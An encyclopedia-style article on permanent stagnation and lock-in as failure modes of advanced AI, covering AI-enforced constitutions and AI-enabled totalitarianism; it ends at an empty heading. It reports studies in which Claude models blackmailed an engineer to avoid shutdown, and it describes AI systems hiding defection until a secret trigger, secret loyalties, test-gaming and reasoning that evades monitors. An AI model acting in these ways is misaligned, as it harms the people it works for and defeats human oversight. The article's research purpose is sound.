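# Civilizational stagnation as a failure mode of advanced AI

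## What stagnation means and how it differs from catastrophe

Civilizational stagnation is a long period in which a society's institutions, ideas or power arrangements stop changing in ways that matter, though its people survive. Some philosophers who write about advanced AI count permanent stagnation among the worst outcomes the technology could cause, nearly as bad as human extinction.

A stagnant society need not be poor or visibly cruel. Suppose that two hundred years from now everyone has a comfortable home, excellent medicine and as much leisure as they want. The constitution dates from the decade when AI overtook human workers. AI systems enforce it, and no vote, strike or coup can change any of it. The same small council has governed ever since, because its members no longer age. Most citizens approve of the council, because it chose the dispositions they were born with. The council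 doesn't need to spy on them, because it knows they will never rebel. The philosopher William MacAskill describes most of these elements in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He thinks contented subjects like these are much more likely than a population that secretly hates its rulers.

The case for ranking a stagnant society near extinction rests on how much of the future is lost in both. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, said in an interview with Andy Fitch that extinction would destroy the present and also everything that thousands of later generations could have achieved. A society that can never correct its mistakes loses a good part of those achievements too. If it mistreats a group whose suffering nobody has noticed yet, it will go on doing so. The comparison requires caring a great deal about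 people who don't exist yet. Anyone who counts only the living will find the two outcomes very different, since only extinction kills everyone.

Most of this literature assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It also assumes progress on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or owners intend. An AI-enforced constitution depends on alignment because it stays fixed only as long as the AI systems keep the goal of enforcing it.

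### Bostrom's and Ord's categories

Writers have grouped a frozen society with extinction since at least Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal, so its worst outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

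The distinction depends largely on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. He classed a worldwide dark age the same way, provided that it passed.

He then divided existential risks into four groups, using "posthumanity" to mean a stage at which technology has extended human abilities far beyond their present limits. In a 2013 paper he gave the groups plainer names and slightly changed what they covered.

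| Name in 2002 | Later name | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A tyrant or terrorist releases an engineered virus |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Human life continues but never reaches posthumanity | A world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | Posthumanity arrives, but as a very narrow slice of what was possible and desirable | An intolerant world regime controls advanced technology |
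| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | A posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses what people value | Evolutionary competition wears values away |

The comfortable society of two hundred years from now could belong in either of the middle rows. If its government has halted technology, it is a crunch. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement taking over the world and using surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible, citing Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He added that a world government may not be necessary, since progress has stopped for long periods in many places without one. If technology keeps advancing and only the rulers' values stay fixed, the same society is a shriek. A small group in control of the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could select its goals, and the world might then permanently reflect that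 group's idiosyncrasies.

Bostrom's "permanent stagnation" is therefore narrower than stagnation in the broad sense, which covers both rows of the table. He thought crunches were much less probable than bangs, but gave shrieks "substantial probability". These were one philosopher's judgements from the start of the century, with no model behind them, but the distinction still matters because AI makes shrieks, rather than crunches, easier to imagine.

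Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes all such losses as ways of getting stuck in a bad set of futures. Humans could go extinct, civilization could collapse and never recover, or civilization could survive in an "unrecoverable dystopia", fixed in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord gave Fitch the example of "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. The book also sorts dystopias by who wants them. A small group may force one on everyone else, people may be unable to coordinate their way out of a world that nobody likes, or people may mistakenly want the world they have. The last kind is the hardest to recognise from inside because hardly anyone there would report a problem.

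"Little or no value" and Bostrom's "drastically" are both high thresholds, though, and a decent but stagnant society could fall well short of its potential without meeting either. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, illustrates this with a hypothetical case and invented numbers. Advanced bioweapons give humanity a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk entirely, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the world government yields 99 on average and accepting it yields 95. Minimising existential catastrophe would nevertheless mean accepting it. The comparison depends on the 5% loss lasting as long as civilization does, but if such losses can be permanent, mild stagnation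 can reduce the future's expected value more than a small risk of extinction does.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is the usual term for the point at which a state of affairs becomes permanent, but writers disagree about what it means. The most careful treatment, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), quotes Ord as applying the term when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change", and objects that this depends on whose ability to make changes is meant. For example, AI judges built to dislike constitutional amendments might have the power to amend the constitution but never use it. Ord's wording doesn't make clear whether change is impossible in that case or merely unwanted, unless someone first decides which beings have which options.

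Their own definition is based on predictability, which avoids the question. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of civilizations like this one but still can't foresee chance events such as the weather. Suppose this observer gives ten possible world constitutions a 10% chance each of prevailing in the end. After a war, two of them have a 45% chance each and the other eight share the remaining 10%. On this definition, a lock-in event has happened, even though neither leading constitution is in force yet.

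Extinction also counts as lock-in, because humanity's long-run future is uncertain before it and has only one possible outcome after it. Lock-in is therefore a broader idea than stagnation, and it doesn't require that anything stand still. Finnveden and colleagues mention a future in which independent groups set off to colonize space in different directions, making global coordination permanently infeasible. Each group might keep changing forever, but the groups would remain disunited. Stagnation can also occur without lock-in, as in Bostrom's example of a dark age that eventually ends.

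The definition has a drawback, which the people who proposed it acknowledge. It treats a ruler who rashly and permanently imposes his first guess about the good society the same as a thoughtful population that is still open to argument but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows of, but he finds the term awkward. It suggests that change is impossible, whereas in some of the cases he most wants to describe, those in power could change society but don't. There is also no clear threshold at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant". He prefers to speak of persistent path dependence. Path dependence means that an early event that could have gone otherwise shapes what happens much later. MacAskill also requires that the effect be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's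 lifetime, and that it predictably alter how good the future is likely to be.

His example is a contest between the United States and China for global dominance after the creation of aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect the long-run future.

Treating lock-in as a matter of degree also lets him estimate it roughly. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses another definition of lock-in, in which civilization enters, or begins sliding towards, a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. It estimates that lock-in in this sense is at least as likely this century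 as extinction. Neither estimate comes from data, and they are useful mainly for showing how seriously people who have thought about the question take it.

### Power, institutions and values

*Beyond Existential Risk* names three things that could become permanent: who holds power, how institutions work, and what people value. Beliefs belong with values. Holden Karnofsky gives a similar list in *Weak point in "most important century"*, separating rulers from dominant religions or ideologies. In practice, one of these can become permanent without the others, though a dictator would presumably want to fix them all at once.

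Values can long outlast rulers. MacAskill notes that the liberal values in the US Constitution have survived for about 250 years in modified but recognisable form, though the people in office have changed many times. Parents who could choose their children's moral outlook might entrench the prevailing norms of their day without any dictator. A dictator's values can also change while he remains in power. MacAskill grants that a world ruler might reflect and later give up power, though he thinks reflection is less likely in someone who never has to hear an opposing argument. For the long run, MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any particular person or regime.

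Institutions such as a constitution can stay fixed while almost everything decided under them changes. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Whether such an order would be a failure is a separate dispute.

Technology may keep advancing while a society's rulers and values stay fixed. An extremely cautious regime might halt invention to avoid situations that its founding values can't judge, and Finnveden and colleagues think values would be easiest to preserve in such a society. But a society that stopped too early could not leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, so a regime that plans for billions of years has a reason to keep inventing. MacAskill expects AGI to drive an explosion of new technology and entrenchment to happen during it. New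 medicines and rapid economic growth are therefore poor evidence that a society can still replace its rulers or revise its morals.

### The hazard rate

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep things as they were. Karnofsky lists what stopped them: rulers die, new generations replace old ones, governments can't watch everything, climates and resources shift, some governments want improvement, and rival societies attack. Each raises the hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime or arrangement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

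If a regime has the same hazard rate h, or chance of ending, every year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t. At an illustrative rate of 2%, half of all regimes are gone in about 34 years, and the chance that a given regime lasts a thousand years is roughly one in 600 million. An even chance of lasting a thousand years requires a rate of about 0.07% a year, roughly 29 times lower. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a rate a thousand times lower again.

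A regime's survival so far is weak evidence of which of these rates it faces. A regime with a 0.07% hazard rate will almost certainly survive 34 years, but so will half of those with a 2% rate.

Real hazard rates change over time, and MacAskill bases an argument on this. Leaders who are very likely to hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If they have a 90% chance of staying in power through each period, they have about an even chance of lasting a thousand years, even if they never planned that far ahead. But the regime would still fall eventually if the risk stayed at 10% per period. To last permanently, it would also have to keep reducing that risk.

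The same arithmetic applies to open societies. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if an open society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a permanent order, it should be expected to end up in one eventually. At 0.07% a year, the chance that it has done so reaches about 50% within a thousand years. The society could escape this by pushing the yearly chance towards zero and keeping it there, but its openness would then be an extremely stable feature of the world.

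## The view that AI could keep an institution's goals fixed

Every institution so far has had to pass its goals from one generation of people to the next, and the goals have changed along the way. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument that AI could prevent this change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, with AGI, an institution could store detailed goals without loss and staff itself with AI systems that pursue them faithfully. If it also had enough power, it could defend itself for at least millions of years. AGI would let an institution push its hazard rate, the yearly chance that it ends, very close to zero.

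They argue only that this is feasible. They spend a few pages on whether anyone would do it, and allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. They also don't think it would necessarily be possible as soon as AGI exists, since developing AI with the right stabilising features could take longer. The argument assumes AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence.

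### Storing goals in minds instead of texts

Founders who wanted to bind later generations have mostly had to rely on writing, which preserves their words well but little of what they would have thought about cases that nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible. The people who wrote it still influence the world, but they recorded too little of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise.

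A stored mind would leave fewer gaps, because an institution could ask it about each new case. One candidate is a whole-brain emulation of the founder, a detailed software copy of the founder's brain. But people's goals are partly about themselves, so two copies of the founder might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. Human values also change with hunger, age and social pressure. Finnveden and colleagues therefore put more weight on AI systems designed for the purpose, which they also expect to arrive sooner. Such a system could discuss edge cases with the founder at length, and use a huge amount of data about the founder to predict what they would have said.

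The institution's goal could be almost anything, such as ensuring that people make major decisions democratically, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, ensuring that everyone reveres a particular religion, or doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. The exceptions are goals that conflict with their own preservation, such as a principled objection to lock-in.

The AI company Anthropic already has a small version of the problem with texts. Its *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, and it uses the document in training them. Yet Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), an analysis of 300,000 conversations, acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in the millions of conversations Claude has each day, and that each Claude model reflects slightly different training decisions.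 An institution that kept only its founding text, and trained a new AI on it every few years, might get a somewhat different AI each time, so to keep its goals exactly it would have to keep the trained AI.

### Copies, error correction and votes

An AI system is a file of numbers, which computers can copy exactly. But hardware occasionally corrupts a digit, and over millions of years the errors would add up. The simplest remedy is to store each digit several times and take the majority value. Other error-correcting codes are more efficient. A theorem in information theory shows that, for long enough messages, such codes can make the chance of error arbitrarily small while increasing the storage by only a fixed factor.

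These methods work only on digital data, because a machine can restore a damaged 1 to exactly 1, whereas small errors in a continuous quantity accumulate. They also require errors to be independent, and copies in the same computer can fail together. A meteor that hits the computer destroys them all, however they are encoded. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

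Majority voting can protect decisions as well as data. Suppose several copies of an AI judge rule on whether an act violates a constitution, and each copy independently makes a mistake 1% of the time. A panel of three gets a ruling wrong only if at least two of its members do. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. For a panel of five, the chance falls to about 0.001%.

Each additional pair of judges cuts the error rate by a factor of roughly thirty, so an institution with thirty times as many rulings to make could keep its total number of mistakes about the same by adding two judges to each panel. Error-corrected computing generally follows a similar rule, with the hardware required for each step growing only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the overhead would be manageable even for enormous computations.

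But voting can't correct a flaw that all the copies share. Suppose a common blind spot makes every judge wrong on the same one case in a thousand. A panel of three now errs about 0.13% of the time, and a panel of five or a million errs about 0.1% of the time. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share flaws because they have the same training. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore recommends votes only against drift that is effectively random, and suggests that the voters have slightly different backgrounds. Greater differences between the judges make their mistakes more independent, but also make it less certain that they all have the founders' goals.

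### AI staff and checks against drift

Even a perfectly stored record of an institution's goals wouldn't help if its officials pursued different ones. Human officials care about survival, status and sex as well as their jobs. Finnveden and colleagues think AI officials could be more single-minded, and that the institution could test them in many simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. An institution that no longer relied on human soldiers and police would also be safe from their disloyalty.

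This requires a solution to alignment, but they think an easier version would do. The AI would only need to be human-level. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant power, meaning one with no military or economic rival, could forbid competing systems. And the AI's values would only need to be close to the founders'. Founders might well prefer one imperfect handover to an AI over an endless series of imperfect ones to their descendants.

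The harder problem is that AI officials have to learn. Error correction can undo hardware faults, but it won't undo a change of mind that comes from reading an argument. Learning would be harmless if developers could build an AI whose goals were cleanly separate from its knowledge. But human values seem to consist of many overlapping habits and intuitions, and if AGI is similar, some new experience might shift its goals. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule this out, but they propose ways for the institution as a whole to keep its values even if those of individual systems sometimes drift.

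The institution would frequently reset an AI doing routine work to a tested state. For jobs that need months of accumulated knowledge, it would rely on supervisors who had seen much less of the material. For example, an AI engineer might think about a new design for a long time, but copies that had barely studied the subject would have to approve it. For a novel or high-stakes decision, the institution would start up an unaltered original and tell it only what it needed to judge the case.

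Even a short briefing can be slanted, so the institution could brief several copies of the original in different ways and let them argue. Suppose a constitution promises a vote to every citizen, and the judges have to decide whether digital minds are citizens. Copies that first hear about the interests of digital minds might say yes, while copies that first hear how cheaply a politician could manufacture a million voters might say no. If so, the order of the arguments is influencing a decision that the founders' goals should have settled. Finnveden and colleagues treat this sensitivity to order as one symptom of drift.

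Another symptom is that the original system, after hearing a fair summary of a later system's reasoning, is sure the later system has broken a rule. This test is easy to get wrong because a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. The institution would need either a strict definition of a fair summary or original systems that were very reluctant to condemn later ones.

A disloyal AI might also pass every test while waiting for a signal that the testers couldn't fake. It might, for example, behave well until shown the factors of a particular enormous number. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers may have no feasible way to find them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closely supervising an AI whenever it receives such an input, and using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, to look beforehand for any intention to defect.

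All of these checks compare later opinions with earlier ones, so they would block moral learning as readily as corruption. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the same methods would suppress changes that come from reflection and better information, and expresses the hope that many institutions would want to allow such changes.

### An AI-enforced constitution

MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, combines these pieces in one example. A dominant power wants to preserve a constitution, which could be very complex. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police AI might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal systems, and refer disputes to the AGI. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine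 how it behaves, in many locations. As the enforcing systems learn and their weights change, it reloads the original AGI to check that their goals have stayed the same.

MacAskill compares this last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Reloading would add a lot to a written constitution, because justices read an old text with modern views, and its meaning can shift as those views change. But the ghosts would bring back the opinions of the 1780s along with the intended meaning. Madison, for example, owned slaves, so he would have been a poor authority on whether to abolish slavery.

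The founders could avoid this problem by giving the original AI a different goal, such as revising the constitution whenever it finds a better argument. The checks would then protect a procedure for change. But the founders would still have to decide in advance what counts as a better argument, and the original AI would keep applying their standard.

A single country could carry out the scheme within its borders even without a dominant power, and its constitution could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power. A society could also settle its constitution gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that first makes society stable in general ways, then reflects for centuries and becomes steadily less likely to change its mind. Such a society might end up with permanent values without any clear point at which they became permanent.

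### Stagnation as the easy way to stay stable

Some argument might reliably make AI judges doubt the institution's founding principles, or disagree with one another however long they talked. A sufficiently cautious institution could keep the argument away from them. If it had to rule on the matter, it could choose a mediocre option that was clearly not disastrous. It could then build a weak AI to recognise the argument in future and filter it out.

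Finnveden and colleagues argue further that the institution could decline to investigate any philosophical idea it didn't need and, if it were powerful enough, stop everyone else from doing so. Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because nobody would complete the reasoning that exposed the incoherence. At the extreme, the institution could also halt technological progress and all other social change.

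Each restriction makes the engineering easier. In a society where nothing new happens, AI officials need to learn very little, so their goals have few chances to change, and testers can check them in almost every situation they will face.

Stagnation is therefore the least technically demanding form of stability, though the society would miss out on discoveries. A society that AGI had already made extremely rich might not mind this loss much, because people who already have everything they can use gain little from further growth, and some might gladly give it up for security.

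Finnveden and colleagues doubt that purely technological progress would cause much drift, so an institution that was less worried about it could let technology advance and restrict only philosophy.

They also consider the possibility that every institution that reflects seriously enough will arrive at much the same values. This could happen if careful reasoning tends to discover objective moral truths. In that case, an institution with mistaken founding values could keep them permanently only by refusing certain inquiries. Without such convergence, halting philosophy is just an extra precaution.

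### How confident they are

Finnveden and colleagues give different levels of confidence for different parts of the argument.

| Claim | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution could store detailed goals without loss | Seems solid |
| Developers could make AI that pursues those goals | Likely, given enough time and investment |
| The institution could practically eliminate internal drift | More likely than not |
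| A dominant institution could prevent outside disruption | Seems solid, except against alien civilizations |
| A civilization could be stable on Earth for millions of years | Especially confident |
| A society could be stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, leaving aliens aside; they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust |

These are considered judgements with no statistical model behind them. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. The institution needs all of the first four claims to hold, so the argument as a whole can't be more secure than the second and third. Experiments with present-day AI are also most relevant to those two claims.

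### Whether developers can give AI lasting goals

An institution meant to last for centuries needs AI that behaves as intended in situations its developers never imagined. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training produce such behavior. They put Claude models in fictional dilemmas that offered an unethical way to reach a goal. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They used models whose initial training took place before the original blackmail tests were published, so the models couldn't have read about those tests.

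The researchers tried the obvious approach of training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to the test's, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of about 85 million tokens (fragments of words) it fell to about 1%. A set of just 3 million tokens, in which the AI advised users about their dilemmas but faced none itself, worked equally well, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader test of alignment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

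These results support part of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, because they show that values taught in one setting can carry over to a very different one. Developers also seem to have some choice about which values carry over. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. An institution could use this method to instil unusual goals, but it would also face the risk that two AI officials with the same alignment training might act on different values in a new situation.

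Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvements lasted by training several versions of a small model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The improvements persisted. This is the closest these experiments come to testing value drift, but it was an easy test because the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction as the earlier lessons. An institution's AI would have to keep its goals while learning about everything else, including things that conflicted with those goals. The researchers say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit its reward system if the training environment encouraged it to.

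They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Training directly against a test can thus improve the score without much improving the AI, and developers then lose a way to detect the problem. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that when an AI official fails a check, the institution will usually find the cause and modify the design. If each modification taught the AI only to pass that check, the institution's tests would gradually stop detecting problems. To prevent this, the institution would need to keep some tests entirely separate from training.

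Kutasov and colleagues also found that a Claude model misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI character a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then acted like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. All copies of the model would have the same weakness, so a panel of them could vote unanimously for the wrong action.

Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Supervisors who rely on an AI's written reasoning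 will therefore miss more of its thinking.

The alternative is to examine a model's internal computations directly, which is now a priority for Lindsey's team. Finnveden and colleagues expected AI labour to make this affordable. Using numbers they admit are made up, they estimated that a human-level AI could analyse all of its own parameters for within a couple of orders of magnitude of its training cost.

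AI labour is already useful for alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. A rich institution could run vast numbers of such agents, which strengthens the claim that enough effort would solve alignment. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and there is no benchmark for what an AI's goals will be in three hundred years.

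An AI's good behaviour today is only weak evidence that it would keep an institution's goals fixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Experiments so far show that developers can influence how an AI's values extend to new situations and are getting better at it. However, developers can't yet predict the result reliably, and their tests of whether those values persist cover only a single course of training.

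### What happens if alignment fails

Finnveden and colleagues consider what happens if people keep building more numerous and more capable AI systems without solving alignment, and so never learn to give AI lasting goals. They think misaligned AI is more likely to end up ruling the world than history is to continue as usual, with AI-run institutions decaying like all the others. Humanity could avoid a takeover by agreeing not to build such systems. Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether institutions would be stable after one.

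This is a good reply to someone who expects alignment to fail badly, but it is weaker if alignment works fairly well. AI officials might obey their institution for decades and still drift over centuries, without ever trying to seize power. Suppose an institution replaces its AI systems every five years, and each replacement has a 1% chance of changing the institution's goals in some important way. The institution would then have an even chance of keeping its goals for about 345 years, longer than the US Constitution has lasted so far.

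To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the same institution would have to reduce the risk to about one in 290,000 per replacement. It could do this gradually, since Finnveden and colleagues expect knowledge of how to build stable AI to accumulate over time. A panel of seven judges, each with an error rate of 1%, would be accurate enough to vet the replacements if their errors were independent. The institution would therefore have to find judges that didn't share a blind spot, and it might have no way of knowing whether it had succeeded.

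## The view that AI could keep rulers in power indefinitely

A dictator could benefit from loyal AI long before anyone learned to keep an institution's goals fixed for a million years. He would need AI that obeyed him and protection from whatever had brought down other dictators. The economist Bryan Caplan studied the causes of their downfall in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which asked whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century had to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. AI was then a minor part of the subject. Stephen Clare gave it a central place in the argument in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), which he wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

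Both write about totalitarian regimes, which go beyond demanding obedience and try to remake how people think and behave, usually through an official ideology, a single ruling party and police terror. Authoritarian governments that stop short of this have often lasted a long time and, according to Caplan, are arguably still the most common kind of government. Most totalitarian regimes have lasted a few decades at best. Stable totalitarianism would be a totalitarian regime that lasted for many centuries or forever.

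Clare names three forces that have ended these regimes: outside rivals, resistance at home, and the succession problem, the risk that a leader's successors will change course. *AGI and Lock-in* adds a fourth, the arrival of technologies that favour new values. AI could weaken all four, largely by replacing the soldiers, informers and heirs that rulers have had to rely on.

### Rivals abroad

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia. Caplan thinks Hitler would have stayed in power for life if he had been less aggressive abroad, since he faced no serious opposition at home and his generals favoured more caution.

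A state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to conquer them or threaten them into complying. Clare suggests that AI could coordinate large numbers of autonomous weapons, disable enemy equipment through cyberattacks and speed up weapons research. The winner could then monitor everyone else's technology and attack anyone who began to catch up. No state has come close to such dominance. At their peaks, the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols held about 20% of the land and 30% of the people.

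Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan answered in a footnote that modern communications made this highly implausible, because he expected other countries to copy a breakthrough before its inventor could use it to reorder the world. MacAskill takes the opposite view in an essay for Forethought, arguing that AI that improves AI could turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Caplan and MacAskill disagree about whether rivals would copy the technology faster than the leader improved it, and there has not yet been a case that would settle this.

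MacAskill also considers a world in which a ruler could stay in power without defeating rival states, because defending territory is permanently much easier than attacking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology, attackers would have no new ways left to find. A totalitarian state could then survive indefinitely beside free ones, unless something other than military force brought it down.

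### Resistance at home

Rulers need many people to cooperate, but soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers sometimes strike. In *Extreme power concentration*, another 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar (2025) points out that neither kind of refusal would matter if AI did all the military and economic work. The public would have no labour to withhold and no force that could match the state's.

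The same change would also make it easier to seize power. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. An executive at an AI company could make its models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on when it helped to train the next, and the models that the company sold to the army would have it too. Only part of the army would need to use such systems. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

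Armies usually buy new technology slowly, which might give others time to notice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said this slowness made her more worried. An army that had long avoided AI would have little practice vetting it, and might then rush to adopt it because a rival had. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years under that kind of pressure.

AI could also replace informers by reading everyone's messages and watching every camera. Clare thinks this could make it nearly impossible to organise a resistance movement. But Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because they could already suppress resistance without it. Communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and after Stalin's death the Soviet state could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.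 The danger to these regimes came from officials who had privately stopped believing in the system and rose to the top of it.

Surveillance would make little difference unless it revealed what those officials were thinking. Caplan imagined that regimes might one day use brain scans to keep hidden sceptics out of the party, or breed citizens who are not inclined to doubt. Clare's list of AI-assisted technologies includes advanced lie detection, which would also identify hidden sceptics. Still, Caplan's point applies best to regimes willing to kill on an enormous scale. A milder autocracy that faces frequent protests might gain more from surveillance cameras.

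### Heirs

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and both systems softened soon afterwards. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands and moved the country towards a market economy. Caplan argues that the new leaders chose to reform, since conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He concludes that they were simply unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for the old policies.

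He attributes this unwillingness to what they could see of life in other countries. People in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could keep its future leaders from making such comparisons by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian societies are bad at producing new ideas and need to borrow them, so an isolated one falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

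A totalitarian regime with free neighbours must therefore either expose its future leaders to the outside world and risk that they lose faith, or isolate them and risk defeat. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian governments face only a mild version of this dilemma, because many of them provide a reasonable standard of living and have less to hide.

A single totalitarian world state would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stop progressing without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation would make the regime safer, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". He thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century. But each additional state would increase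 the chance that one would liberalise and make the others look bad.

AI could also let dictators do without human heirs, as they have long wanted to. Kim Il-Sung, who founded North Korea, spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. AI-driven medicine might be more effective at extending life. Caplan thinks that if Stalin and Mao could have stayed in peak condition forever, they would probably still be in power.

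A dictator could also leave an AI in charge of the army, the police and the surveillance system, with orders to keep pursuing his goals. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, being able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. The example shows how completely AI might replace heirs, but Stalin did not tolerate equals, and his copies might not have tolerated one another. A ruler would be safer with AI officials that served him or his programme and had no ambitions of their own.

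With officials like that, a totalitarian state might no longer need to rule the world to stay in power. An AI could study a richer neighbour's technology for decades and remain loyal. This assumes that learning doesn't change the AI's goals, which developers can't yet guarantee. If it could, the regime would again face Caplan's dilemma. It could shield its AI officials from unsettling ideas and fall behind, or let them learn and risk losing their loyalty.

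### Technologies that favour new values

Some new technologies have moved power from one group to another without war or uprising. Hadshar mentions the printing press, which helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines, which helped capitalists at the expense of landowners. Each change gave more influence to people with different ideas about how society should work. Caplan cites critics of Orwell who argue that fax machines and photocopiers did something similar in the Soviet bloc by helping people learn about the outside world and organise.

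AGI could itself be the most disruptive technology of this kind, so a ruler would first have to survive its arrival. After that, he might use it to forecast the effects of each new invention and ban those that threatened his rule. He could also wait for discoveries to become rarer as people used up the possible inventions, and to stop altogether at technological maturity. A world state could stop technological development much earlier, as Caplan suggests, but a state with rivals could not.

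### How one AGI project could become a world government

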